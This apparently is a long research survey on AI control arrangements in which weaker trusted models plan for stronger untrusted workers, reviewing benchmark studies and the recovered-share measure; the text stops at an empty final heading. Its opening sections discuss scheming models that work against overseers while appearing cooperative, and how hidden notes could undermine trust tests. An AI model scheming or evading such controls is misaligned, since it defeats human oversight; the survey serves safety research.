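# Weaker trusted models as planners over stronger untrusted workers

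## What the arrangement is and why the weaker model would be in charge

Developers often run AI language models in groups. One model, the planner, keeps track of the overall goal, divides the work, judges the results and decides what comes next. The other models, the workers, each carry out one subtask and report back. The most capable model available is the obvious choice of planner, but in a less common design a weaker model plans and stronger models do the subtasks.

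The reason to put the weaker model in charge is safety. People may have grounds for trusting it that they lack for the stronger models, and they may accept slower or worse work in exchange. The arrangement seems poorly suited to getting the most work done, because deciding what to do next and noticing that a result is wrong are often the hardest parts of a project, and the model least able to do them is responsible for both. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much worse the work gets, which has to be measured by experiment.

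### Trust and capability

The words "trusted" and "untrusted" come from AI control, a branch of safety research on how to use AI models safely even if some of them work against their users. In *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models*, Shlegeris (2023) used "trusted" for a model that people are sure is not working against them, and "untrusted" for a capable model that they cannot be sure about. An untrusted model may behave exactly as its developers intended, but nobody can yet show that it does.

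Trusted models are weaker than untrusted ones because of how people establish trust. Shlegeris knew of only one reliable test at the time, which was to check whether a model is capable of scheming, that is, of working against its overseers while appearing to cooperate. A model that is too weak to scheme is not scheming, so developers can trust it. If a later version becomes capable of scheming, they lose their grounds for trust even if nothing else about the model has changed.

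This depends on the available tests and could change. If researchers found another way to establish that a capable model is safe, they could put that model in charge, and most of the case for a weak planner would disappear. The test also relies on a questionable assumption, that a scheming model would have to work out its strategy in a single pass of computation. A reader objected that models trained by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) might spread their planning over many passes, and Shlegeris conceded that the assumption fails if models can keep hidden notes. The boundary between trusted and untrusted models is therefore uncertain. Wherever it lies, it stays fixed while the strongest models improve, so the capability gap between planner and workers widens.

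The design exploits this sorting. A model that could do serious harm over the course of a project would need both the ability to carry out a long plan and a long-term goal to plan for. The planner has a long-term goal but is weak. The workers are strong, but each one handles a single bounded subtask and keeps no goal or memory beyond it, which makes it a short-horizon worker. (A reader of Shlegeris's post suggested a close relative, with the weak model as "driver" and the strong model supplying only hints.)

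The argument for this arrangement is that a strong model with little context and a short task has fewer chances to do damage than the same model running the whole project for months. That seems right, but it is only an argument, and the size of the benefit is a separate question from the size of the cost. Withholding the project's goal from a strong model limits what it has to work with, but doesn't prove that training left it without aims of its own. The workers also keep some influence over where the project goes, because their results feed into the plan.

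### One turn of the loop

*Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (Liu, 2026) describes the loop in detail for a system that repairs software. The system paired a planner that could only read and write text with workers that had full access to the code. Liu ran it on 200 real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a standard test set. The planner was the stronger model, as is usual, but the steps are the same whichever model plans.

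To fix the bug, the planner reads the bug report, guesses the cause and picks a subtask that would test the guess, such as finding out how the program computes a certain default value. It then writes a brief, the instruction for that one subtask, which tells the worker to find a particular method in a particular file and describe its logic around line 800. The worker opens the files, runs whatever commands it needs and sends back a report, which is a short summary rather than the files themselves. The planner then judges whether it knows enough to write a repair plan. If it doesn't, it issues up to three more subtasks, for at most three rounds. The plan then becomes the next brief. A worker writes the repair, and the planner approves it or returns it with corrections, again for at most three rounds.

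Some of these limits came from experience. In one early run, the planner produced 317 exploration tasks for a single bug and crashed the system. Liu also found that strict briefs, which the worker had to follow exactly, failed whenever the planner misunderstood the code, while loose briefs let the worker drift from correct plans. The compromise was a loose brief on the first attempt and strict ones afterwards. A weak planner would presumably misunderstand the code more often, so strict briefs should fail more often, though Liu did not test that.

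The report is the main information bottleneck in the loop. In *AOrchestra* (2026), another planner-worker system, the planner can only delegate or finish, and it learns about the project only from what workers return, typically a summary of the result, any files, and error messages if something failed. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, use the phrase "coordination tax" for this kind of loss. A model working alone can see its whole history, but a group has to compress that history into messages, which loses some of it.

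The planner also has to combine the workers' reports into a good answer. *ClawArena-Team* (2026), a benchmark for models that manage other models, treats managing other models as a principal–agent problem, economists' term for delegating to someone who knows things you don't. It scores only the final combined answer, so a planner that faithfully passes along correct reports can still fail. In the arrangement described here, the weakest model in the system has to combine the reports.

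Liu tested a loop in which the worker acted freely and the strong planner only reviewed the outcome. It fixed 53% of the bugs, compared with 51% for the worker model alone and 62% for the full loop, so most of the gain came from exploration and planning. This is only one pair of models on one test set, but it gives little reason to expect that a weak planner could help much just by checking the work.

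### Amplification and factored cognition

The idea that a limited overseer can achieve more by splitting up a question is older than these systems. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed a training method called iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. When a question is too hard to answer directly, a human expert breaks it into subquestions, copies of an AI model answer them, and the expert combines the answers. The model then learns to predict the combined answer, and the expert repeats the process with the improved model. The expert does all the work at first, because the model's answers are random, but later mostly coordinates.

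The running example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. The expert might ask which design costs less, which serves passengers better and what could go wrong with each. A question about construction cost leads to further ones, such as which past projects are comparable and what they cost. Weighing the answers involves value judgements, which the human makes at first.

The approach depends on what the paper calls its key assumption, that a human can coordinate several copies of the model to do better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues defended it by pointing out that human organisations often outperform individuals, and added that AI copies are easier to coordinate. The coordination need not be efficient, because the model can learn from any improvement. Nobody has to manage conflicting preferences either, since developers train every copy only to solve the problem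 it is given.

Efficiency matters a good deal when a weak model plans for untrusted workers, because the alternative is to let the strong model do the whole job. The workers are called "untrusted" because nobody can vouch for their preferences.

The experiments also leave the assumption open. They used five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, and a hand-written algorithm split up the problems instead of a human. The model learned almost as fast as it did from correct answers, and the algorithm had to supply only 6,000 to 24,000 decompositions per problem, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. These results are evidence about training, but as the paper acknowledges, they don't show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks. They don't show whether weak models can, either.

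Ought, a research organisation, studied how to split up tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts from a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes at a computer to answer a question and can hand up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes of its own time and 100 assistants, and so on. The question is which problems you could solve this way and which you never could. The helpers make small contributions and "don't know the big picture", much like short-horizon workers. In a later tutorial, Ought explained that this approach is attractive partly because people can supervise the individual steps as well as the final result.

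Language models have since taken over both roles. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), a model writes subquestions and answers each one in a separate context, without seeing the original question. The hypothesis was that this would make a slant in the original question less likely to influence the answers. This reason for isolating subtasks has nothing to do with distrust. However, isolated subtasks can lose context they need, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists which tasks decompose usefully as an open question.

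A large difference from these forerunners is that a weak planner's workers are more able than it is from the start. Ought's assistants are exactly as able as the person they assist, and Christiano's model begins far below its expert. In both cases the gain comes from adding more thinking of roughly the same quality. With a weak planner, the gain has to come from the workers' skill at each piece. Splitting the work may well reduce that gain, because a strong worker could have used the context that the split removes.

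### Four pairings and two baselines

To find out how much the design loses, an experimenter needs one weak model, one strong model and six measurements on the same tasks.

| Planner | Worker | What the score is for |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Strong | The arrangement itself |
| Strong | Strong | The effect of splitting the work when both models are strong |
| Strong | Weak | The usual cost-saving design, for comparison |
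| Weak | Weak | The effect of splitting the work with no strong model present |
| Weak model alone | none | The lower baseline |
| Strong model alone | none | The upper baseline |

The main measure is the recovered share, the fraction of the distance between the two single models that the pair covers:

recovered share = (weak planner with strong worker − weak alone) / (strong alone − weak alone)

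Suppose, with invented scores, that the weak model alone gets 30, the strong model alone gets 70, and the pair gets 50. The pair gains 20 of the 40 points between the two models, so the recovered share is one half. The share is 0 if the strong workers add nothing to the weak model's score, and 1 if the pair scores as well as the strong model alone, so that putting the weak model in charge doesn't reduce performance.

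Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had already used this formula in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where they trained strong models on labels from weaker models and called the ratio "performance gap recovered". When a GPT-2-level model labelled the training data for GPT-4, the ratio on language tasks was typically about half, and nearly 80% with a modified training objective. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still uses the measure. These figures are not forecasts for a weak planner, because the trained strong model in those experiments did each task by itself, without anyone dividing the work into pieces for it.

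When the recovered share is one half, the second row of the table, strong planner with strong worker, shows why the other half was lost. Suppose that pairing scores 62. Then 8 of the 20 lost points (70 − 62) are structural loss, which comes from splitting the work even when both models are strong. The other 12 (62 − 50) are weak-planner loss, which comes from replacing the strong planner with a weak one. If strong with strong had scored 52, 18 of the 20 points would be structural loss, so a better planner would hardly help and the developer should work on the briefs and reports instead.

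Structural cost can be negative, because dividing the work sometimes helps. Kim and colleagues compared single models with several kinds of group across 260 configurations. Relative to a single model, group performance ranged from 80.8% better, on financial analysis with a central coordinator, to 70% worse, on a planning task where each step depended on the ones before. Every kind of group did at least 39% worse on that planning task. They also found that extra agents tended to hurt once a single model scored above roughly 45% on a task. If that holds up, structural cost will be highest where the strong model is most useful, though their statistical model explains only a little over a third of the variation in results. They also held total computation fixed, so each member of a group had less to work with, and a developer who paid for more computation might see smaller losses.

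Experimenters often don't test one of the two models alone, which makes the results very hard to interpret. Without a score for the weak model alone, a respectable score for the pair may only reflect what the planner could have done unaided. For example, Liu's weak planner with weak workers fixed 42% of 50 bugs, but the same weak model with no planner fixed 44% of them. A score for the strong model alone is needed to measure how much performance is lost by using the safety measure. The single models also need comparable resources. Liu's strong planner with weak workers slightly beat the strong model alone, 62% to 60%, but it used between 4 and 12 worker sessions per bug, while the strong model had one.

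Researchers also need both baselines to check that there is a gap to recover. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) reports a pair of models for which the ratio has no sensible meaning, because the supposedly weak model scored 0.894 on a test of everyday reasoning and the strong one scored 0.891.

A small gap between the two models' scores is nearly as much of a problem for the recovered share. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to put a smaller planner over larger workers. It tested models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on GAIA, a set of questions that call for web searches and other tools. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the small model alone scored 21.8, the large one alone 23.0, and the small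 planner with large workers 23.6, a recovered share of 150%. But the same planner scored 23.0, a share of 100%, with workers of 1.7 billion parameters, which were weaker than the planner itself. The small and large models were only 1.2 points apart, so the ratio is mostly noise.

With reasoning switched off, the gap between the two models in the same study is wider and the result is worse. The small model alone scored 15.2 and the large one 20.6, while the small planner with large workers scored 13.3. That is below the small model's score alone, so the recovered share is about −35%.

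## Dividing the work and writing instructions: what weak planners lose without training

When a planner divides the work badly or writes a poor brief, a worker can follow its brief perfectly and still produce something useless. These also seem to be the mistakes a strong worker is least able to make up for, because it applies its skill only after the planner has decided what to ask for. Most of the evidence comes from off-the-shelf planners that were instructed to plan but not specially trained for it.

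### What a good division and a good brief require

Suppose someone asks who the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton, was. *Think Big, Search Small* (Cai, Zhao and Li, 2026) uses this example in its study of systems that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A good plan has one worker find Hugh's father and then another find the father's mother. The planner can't write the second worker's instructions until the first worker reports back. It also has to work out the chain of family relations by itself, because the workers in this system never see the original question.

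Cai and colleagues required each brief to be a question, usually about one attribute or relation of one thing, that makes sense to someone who knows nothing else about the project. "Who was his mother?" meets this requirement only if "his" is replaced with the father's full name. The rule matters most for short-horizon workers, which can't use earlier subtasks to fill in missing context.

Briefs for software are harder to write, because a repair rarely fits into one question. Liu found that planners tended towards one of two extremes. Some told the worker to read particular lines of a particular file, which left it no room to notice anything else. Others in effect wrote "fix the bug", which left the whole problem to the worker. A useful brief lies between these extremes. The planner explains what is wrong, where and why, and the worker decides how to fix it. Even strong planners had trouble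 doing this consistently. Liu attributes the difficulty to training, because models learn from sessions in which one model reads, thinks and edits by itself, and those sessions seldom include writing a specification for somebody else. This explanation is plausible, but he did not test it by training a model differently.

A brief also has to suit the worker. When Liu told GPT-5-mini, a small and cheap model, to investigate how two features of a program interact, it often described what it was going to do and then did none of it. It was reliable only when given one specific instruction at a time. A stronger worker could presumably handle vaguer briefs, which is one reason to hope that a weak planner would be good enough if its workers were strong.

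### What splitting the work costs when the models are equal

Some jobs turn out worse when divided, however well the planner divides them. Kim and colleagues measured this loss from division itself on six sets of tasks by using the same model in every role. In one of their designs, an orchestrator, which is effectively a planner, directs three workers for up to five rounds. The scores below are averages over eight or nine models.

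| Tasks | Single model | Orchestrator and workers | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | 0.631 | +80.8% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 0.318 | about 0.32 | +0.2% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 0.629 | 0.621 | −1.2% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 0.522 | 0.506 | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 0.344 | 0.278 | −19.2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 0.568 | 0.282 | −50.3% |

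Every kind of group did badly on the Minecraft tasks, which are sequential planning problems. The 70% loss was for a group whose members never communicated, and the smallest loss, 39%, was for one that combined an orchestrator with direct exchanges between workers. A group with a plain orchestrator lost 50.3%, so the group structure alone accounted for a loss of about 29 points out of 57, even without a weaker model in charge.

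The reason is fairly clear from the transcripts. To craft a diorite wall, a single model looked up the recipe, moved the diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. The orchestrator split this among three workers. One researched the recipe, which takes a single lookup, and another checked an inventory that everyone could already see. Only the third did anything necessary. Dividing the work helped in financial analysis because a company's regulatory news, filings and operations are separate topics, and a single model working through them in sequence did not cover them broadly enough.

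The software and command-line rows are based on only 20 tasks per model and design, and Kim and colleagues estimate that individual scores are uncertain by roughly 20 points either way. The 3.1% loss on software repair is therefore consistent with no loss.

Cai and colleagues compared single models with planner-worker pairs of the same model on 3,869 Wikipedia questions that each planner had to break up. They tested six model sizes, from 1.7 billion parameters up to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Splitting the work raised the share of exactly correct answers by 4.5 to 8.6 percentage points. They attribute the gain to the planner seeing only short reports from its workers, while a single model accumulates every passage it retrieves.

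Part of the gain for the smallest models, such as the 1.7-billion-parameter planner, may come from having a larger model write the answers. As the paper describes the setup, a model working alone wrote its own answers, but in the split system a separate 32-billion-parameter model always wrote them. This difference can't explain the gains of 5.5 points for the 32-billion-parameter model or 4.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so splitting the work probably does help somewhat.

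The safety argument depends on workers not remembering earlier steps, and this part of the design may also lower performance. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PEAR* on 84 tasks in banking, team chat, travel and office work, such as updating a rent payment or finding a French restaurant for lunch. They compared systems in which both models remembered earlier steps with systems in which only the planner did. In seven of nine pairings, removing the worker's memory raised or lowered the score by less than five points. The other two pairings, both with Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner, lost about ten points. Removing the planner's memory as well lowered the score by between 11 and 34 points.

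That is encouraging for the arrangement, where the planner already holds the long-term memory. But these tasks were short. A worker that starts afresh on the fortieth subtask of a research project has missed much more than one that starts afresh on the fourth step of a hotel booking.

### A weak planner for software repair

Liu's experiment on software bugs, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the strong model and GPT-5-mini as the weak one, shows what happens when the planner is poor. Sonnet directing GPT-5-mini did about as well as Sonnet alone, and Liu estimates that Sonnet used about 6,600 tokens (word fragments) per bug as planner, compared with 30,000 when it did everything. In this pairing, the strong model was useful mostly for its thinking about the bug, and a cheap model could write the code.

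With GPT-5-mini in both roles, the system fixed 21 of 50 bugs, one fewer than GPT-5-mini alone, and used roughly five times as many tokens. The weak planner therefore brought no visible benefit. Liu goes further and concludes that structure without a capable planner is worse than no structure, but a difference of one bug can't support that. In an earlier trial, two runs with identical models and settings also differed by one bug, fixing five and four out of ten.

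The comparison with the strong planner is more informative. On the same 50 bugs and with the same weak workers, Sonnet's plans led to 32 repairs and those of the weak planner, GPT-5-mini, led to 21, a gap of 22 percentage points. With only 50 bugs, the true gap could easily be half that or much larger.

The weak planner wrote plans that looked plausible but named file paths that did not exist and proposed changes that missed the cause of the bug. It also confidently misread the workers' reports. The workers then carried out its plans. Further rounds did not help much, because each one tended to produce a new wrong approach instead of correcting the last.

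The planner worked only from text, but Liu found that even a strong planner did worse when it could also read the code. On a development set of five bugs, it solved none or one with access to the code, often because it opened a file and declared that someone had already fixed the bug. Without access it solved two, or three with further rounds of exploration. Five bugs prove very little, but the failure is odd enough to be worth checking for in other systems.

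Liu's experiment doesn't establish his general lesson that directing "requires a genuine capability gap", with the planner above the worker. If it did, a weak planner couldn't direct strong workers. Replacing Sonnet with GPT-5-mini as planner removed the gap between planner and worker, but it also made the planner considerably worse at understanding bugs, and either change could explain the worse results. A planner may only need to be good enough for the project, whatever its workers can do. Separating the two explanations would require testing GPT-5-mini as planner over Sonnet workers, but Liu didn't test any weak planner over a strong worker.

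One of his cases hints at what a capable worker might add. A bug in astropy, a Python library for astronomers, needed an extra parameter called `start_line` that the plan did not mention. The system fixed the bug only because the worker noticed the need for it while writing the repair and added it unasked. Liu traces the omission to the reports from the exploration phase, which had said nothing about the parameter, so the planner had no reason to ask about it. (The explanation is a little shaky, since his own list of versions has the planner able to read files in that early version.)

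A better planner might have missed the parameter too, because some details emerge only during the work, and any planner that relies on summaries will miss some of them. This loss is therefore at least partly structural, and repairing it takes a worker that can see the problem and is allowed to depart from the plan.

### Changing one model at a time

Dong and colleagues tested the missing combination. Their planner breaks up the user's request and instructs an executor (their word for a worker), which uses the tools. They tested many pairs of models from four families and ran each pair five times. In three of the families, at least one pair puts a weaker model in charge of a stronger one. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

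| Weaker and stronger model | Both weak | Weak planner, strong worker | Strong planner, weak worker | Both strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini | 57.7 | 48.7 | 71.8 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.6 | 33.8 | 40.8 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 76.2 | 78.1 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

Compared with using strong models in both roles, replacing the planner with the weaker model lowered performance by about 22 points in the GPT family and 31 in the Gemini family. Replacing only the worker did not lower performance in the GPT family but lowered it by 24 points in the Gemini family. In the Gemini family, giving a weak planner stronger workers closed only about an eighth of the gap between the all-weak and all-strong pairs.

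More surprisingly, GPT-5-nano scored nine points lower with the stronger workers than with copies of itself, a gap well above the run-to-run variation of about three points. A more capable worker may carry out a bad instruction more thoroughly, or GPT-5-nano's instructions may happen to suit copies of itself. We can't tell which from the published scores.

Dong and colleagues conclude that a weak planner limits the whole system and that stronger executors can't offset it, but the DeepSeek row doesn't fit that conclusion. The weak DeepSeek planner with strong workers came within a point of the all-strong pair and did better than a strong planner with weak workers. However, the all-weak and all-strong pairs differ by less than three points, about the size of the variation between runs, so there was almost no capability gap between the models. The row shows that a planner slightly weaker than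 its workers does little harm on these tasks.

A better planner did not always help. With GPT-5-nano as worker, the full GPT-5 model scored 72.3 as planner and GPT-5-mini scored 71.8. Claude Opus 4.1 directing Claude Sonnet 4 scored 80.6, lower than the 84.9 for Sonnet 4 directing itself. On easy office tasks, extra planning ability seems to stop helping above some level, and a developer with a trusted model above that level would lose very little by using it as planner. GPT-5-nano was below that level. However, the study has no scores for single models, so we can't tell how much any of these pairs lost compared with letting the strong model do the whole job.

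Cai and colleagues isolated the two roles more carefully. They first fixed the worker at 1.7 billion parameters and tried planners of increasing size. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 27.9% with a planner of the same size as the worker to 39.2% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a gain of about 11 points. Then they fixed DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the planner and increased the size of the worker over the same range, which added only 2.6 points. When a language model graded the answers for meaning instead of exact wording, the gains were about 16 points from larger planners and 4 from larger workers.

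The grandmother question shows one way small planners lost those points. The 1.7-billion-parameter planner misread "paternal" and asked for Hugh's mother. The worker reported that she was Anne Livingstone. The planner then asked for Anne Livingstone's parents, and the system answered with Helenor Hay, when the right answer was Margaret Montgomerie. Every lookup was accurate. A much better worker would also have reported Anne Livingstone, because the brief asked for Hugh's mother.

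This looks like strong evidence against weak planners, but the combination that matters is again missing. Cai and colleagues tested strong workers only under a strong planner, whose briefs were already clear. Their 2.6 points therefore measure what better workers add when the planning is good. A little more emerges from combining their results for same-model pairs with the first series of tests:

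| Planner | Smallest worker (1.7 billion) | Worker the same size as the planner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 28.0 | 27.3 |
| 8 billion | 29.6 | 31.7 |
| 14 billion | 32.3 | 36.6 |
| 32 billion | 33.9 | 36.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.2 | 41.8 |

Better workers raised scores by up to 4.3 points for the middle-sized planners and not at all for the planner with 4 billion parameters. The gains don't grow towards the top of the table, as they should if weak planners got more out of good workers than strong planners do. None of these workers is stronger than its planner, so the table is only indirect evidence about weak planners over stronger workers. Żywot and colleagues tested this directly on web questions with a smaller planner over larger workers. With reasoning switched off, the combination scored below the small model alone.

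### Strong workers under a weak orchestrator

Kim and colleagues obtained a contrasting result on BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions require finding and combining information from many web pages. They paired a strong model with a weak one from the same company: GPT-5 with GPT-5 nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.0 Flash. In all three families, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers.

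The Anthropic team did better with a weaker orchestrator. Claude Sonnet 3.7 directing Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.42, while a team made up entirely of Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.32. The OpenAI and Google teams got worse when a weak orchestrator replaced the strong one, so a developer can't assume that putting the weaker model in charge will produce better work as well as more safety.

The Anthropic figure is weak evidence. The main study used 100 questions from this set. If the mixed teams answered the same ones, the difference is ten questions, which is about one and a half standard errors if the two runs are independent, and chance produces differences of that size fairly often. The all-strong team was also easy to beat. The same Sonnet 4.5 models scored 0.37 when they debated as equals and voted, without an orchestrator, so something seems to have gone wrong in the team that Sonnet 4.5 led.

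The paper is also inconsistent about the result. Its 2026 revision describes 13 mixed teams on the same questions and reports that those with an orchestrator scored an average of 12.6 points below the corresponding all-strong teams. According to the caption, every such team did worse, which seems to conflict with the result for a mixed Anthropic team that did better. The broader finding that strong workers were worth more than a strong orchestrator is better supported, since it appeared in all three model families, but the evidence still comes from one kind of task.

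### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree about whether a developer with one strong and one weak model should use the strong one as the planner or the worker. Kim and colleagues favour the worker, while Dong and colleagues favour the planner in the two model families with a real gap between the strong and weak models. But in the arrangement considered here, safety requires the weak model to be the planner, so the relevant question is how much worse a weak planner does than a strong one when the workers are strong in both cases. The studies agree more closely on this. The weak planner made results worse for the GPT and Gemini pairs in Dong and colleagues' study, and for the OpenAI and Google teams, but not the Anthropic team, in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

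The kind of task probably explains much of the remaining conflict. The Wikipedia questions were hard to break into parts, but the parts were easy to look up. A worker with 1.7 billion parameters handled the lookups almost as well as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and after some training for the worker's role it matched the larger model, with 41.8% of answers exactly correct. Ability therefore mattered mainly in planning. BrowseComp-Plus questions are hard to look up. An average single model solves fewer than a third of them, and the worker needs persistence and judgement about sources to find the right page.

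On this reading, a strong model helps most in whichever role contains the difficulty, and a weak planner is tolerable when the subtasks are the hard part. I would expect weak planners to be better suited to projects with an obvious outline and demanding pieces. This explanation can't be complete, though, because the OpenAI and Google teams faced the same web questions as the Anthropic team and still did worse with a weak orchestrator.

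The chance to revise a plan is a less promising explanation for why weak planners fail in some systems and not in others, because all of these systems allowed revision. The Wikipedia planner had up to four rounds, Liu's had three for exploration and three for repair, and Kim and colleagues' orchestrator had five. Extra rounds can help a competent planner. Dong and colleagues allowed more rounds in their memory experiment than in their main one, and GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini as its worker rose from 69% to 85%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro paired with itself fell from 64% to 55%. The memory experiment included none of their weak-over-strong pairs, but the unproductive repair rounds under Liu's weak planner suggest that revision helps only a planner that can tell what went wrong.

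The "strong" workers also differed a good deal in strength. Dong and colleagues put only the middle models of the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families under a weak planner, never GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas Kim and colleagues used the best model they tested in each family. Perhaps a worker has to be very good before it can compensate for poor direction. The difference between families counts against this as a full explanation, because the Anthropic team gained even though Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55 on the general ability index that Kim and colleagues used and GPT-5 scored 71. (GPT-5 nano, the "weak" OpenAI model, scored 59, so "weak" and "strong" mean little outside a single family.) The gap between planner and worker doesn't explain the difference either, since it was 13 points for Anthropic and 12 for OpenAI.

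The remaining possibility is that workers can repair a bad brief only in some systems. In the Wikipedia system they can't, because each worker sees only one question, and even a very capable one couldn't know that the user wanted the father's side of the family. Liu's workers had the complete bug report as well as the plan on their first attempt, and were told to use their own judgement. Kim and colleagues describe software that merges each agent's instructions with a shared template containing the problem description, which suggests that their workers may have seen the original question too. If so, a strong worker could largely ignore a poor division of the work and research the question itself, and the weak orchestrator would mostly have to avoid interfering. They did not test this, but running the same pairs with and without the original question in the brief would be a fairly simple way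 to do so.

Workers that can plan for themselves don't always do better. Cai and colleagues tried an 8-billion-parameter worker that other researchers had trained to answer whole questions on its own. It gave more exactly correct answers than the untrained 1.7-billion-parameter worker, but scored lower when a model judged the answers for meaning, 54.6 to 57.4. They suspect that it replanned and searched too much when it only had to answer a narrow question. Strong general-purpose models have also been trained mostly on whole tasks, so they may have the same problem.

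A worker can correct a misguided brief only if it knows what the brief was for. Telling an untrusted worker this weakens the safety argument for short-horizon workers, which depends on their knowing little about the project. But when Liu made workers follow the plan exactly from the first attempt, the system fixed 26 of 50 bugs, compared with 32 when they could use their judgement first and received strict corrections afterwards. Those plans came from the strong planner, and a weak planner's plans would presumably need repair more often.

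## Training a small model to plan for stronger ones

The weak planners that did badly in the studies by Liu and by Dong and colleagues were general-purpose models that had not been trained to direct other models. Three projects from 2025 used reinforcement learning to train small planners with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The planner proposes plans, stronger models carry them out, and training makes the successful plans more likely. In all three, the planner and its workers together scored higher than the strong models they were compared with. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from planning.

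### One procedure for a whole class of questions

In *Weak-for-Strong*, Nie, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to write "workflows", short Python programs that take a question, call a stronger model as many times as needed, and return an answer. The planner writes one program for a whole class of questions, such as school mathematics problems, and that program runs unchanged on every test question in the class.

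The planner sees a description of the task, an earlier program, and that program's results on validation questions, which have known answers and are set aside for evaluating programs. The results include the percentage correct and some of the wrong answers, each shown with the correct one. The planner writes an analysis of what went wrong, then a new program. If the program crashes on a trial question, the planner has up to three attempts to repair it. The reward is 1 if the new program beats every earlier one on the validation questions, 0.5 if it beats only the previous one, and 0 otherwise.

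At each step the planner wrote five programs, and Nie and colleagues kept all five as training data but continued from the best one. This produced 212 short records, and training on them took only about one hour of GPU time. The trained planner then had ten rounds to improve its program for each set of questions.

With GPT-4o-mini as the worker, the resulting program answered 76.6% of the questions in GSM Hard, a set of school word problems with very large numbers. Without reinforcement learning, the same setup reached 60.6%. The paper is unclear about which planner produced the lower score. Its description of the experiments mentions GPT-4o, but its discussion of the results suggests the untrained 7-billion-parameter model. If it was GPT-4o, a small trained planner beat a much stronger untrained one by 16 points. Otherwise, the difference shows only how much training helped the small model.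 GSM Hard was also one of the five sets used in training, and training added only 0.8 to 6.1 points on the other six sets tested.

GPT-4o-mini scored only 39.5% on GSM Hard when told to reason step by step. The planner's winning program instead asks the worker for five Python solutions, runs them and returns the most common result. It did much better, fairly clearly because language models often make mistakes when they multiply long numbers and the program leaves the multiplication to a computer. Nie and colleagues also tried the program with stronger workers. GPT-4o's score rose from 55.0% to 77.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 53.8% to 78.2%. With the program, all three workers scored within two points of each other, so it worked well but made little use of the stronger workers' extra ability.

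In a second experiment, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the worker, Nie and colleagues trained the planner on two other sets of mathematics questions and then tested it on GSM Hard. It scored 61.8%, compared with 40.6% for the best competing method, which used GPT-4o as planner. What the planner learned carried over to questions outside its training, although it still got ten rounds of feedback on solved examples of the new type. GSM Hard supplied 128 solved examples to practise on, and a research project doesn't come with a comparable set.

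### A complete plan in advance

*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes the Conductor, a 7-billion-parameter planner from the Japanese company Sakana AI that writes a separate plan for each question. The planner's input contains the question, four worked examples and a list of seven workers, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The list identifies the workers only by number, so the planner has to learn by trial and error what each one is good at.

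The planner outputs three lists of equal length, covering up to five steps. The first assigns a worker to each step, the second gives that worker's brief, and the third, the access list, controls which earlier briefs and reports the worker can read. For a programming problem, the planner might tell worker 2 to develop an efficient algorithm and worker 0 to implement it in Python, with access to worker 2's answer. The user receives the last worker's output. The planner writes all three lists before any worker starts, so it doesn't judge results or revise the plan. Nielsen and colleagues also built a version that sees the final answer and can order another round of work. This version raised the average on three benchmarks from 61.9 to 63.0.

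The reward is 0 if a program can't read the three lists, 0.5 if it can but the final answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is right. The planner wrote 64 plans for each training problem. The training method subtracts the group's average reward from each plan's reward and divides by the spread, so a plan is reinforced only if its reward is above the group's average. Training ran for 200 rounds on 960 problems.

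Across seven benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge, the Conductor averaged 77.27, compared with 74.78 for GPT-5, its best worker. Part of this lead comes from having several workers to choose from. Gemini 2.5 Pro is better than GPT-5 at graduate-level science questions and at one of the two programming benchmarks. Sending each benchmark to the worker best at it, without dividing any questions, would have given an average of 75.8.

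Nielsen and colleagues also ran the Conductor with GPT-5 as its only worker, the closest any of these studies comes to testing one weak planner over one strong worker. The Conductor averaged 69.8 on three benchmarks, and GPT-5 alone averaged 68.6. Most of that difference comes from AIME, a 30-question mathematics contest, where the lead was less than one question. A cautious reading is that the weak planner neither helped nor hurt. The recovered share would still be about 1, whatever the 7-billion-parameter planner would have scored alone.

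This is much better than the untrained weak planners managed, but the workers had some protection against bad briefs. In one published example, the question is how much more one person pays than another for discounted show tickets. The planner's first two briefs are to find the cost of 4 tickets at a 25% discount and of 5 tickets at a 30% discount, but neither includes the $20 ticket price. A worker that saw only its brief couldn't have answered. According to the planner's instructions, the first worker also receives the user's question, and the second worker would have needed it too. This fits the earlier suggestion that strong workers can repair poor briefs only when they see the original question.

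### One step at a time

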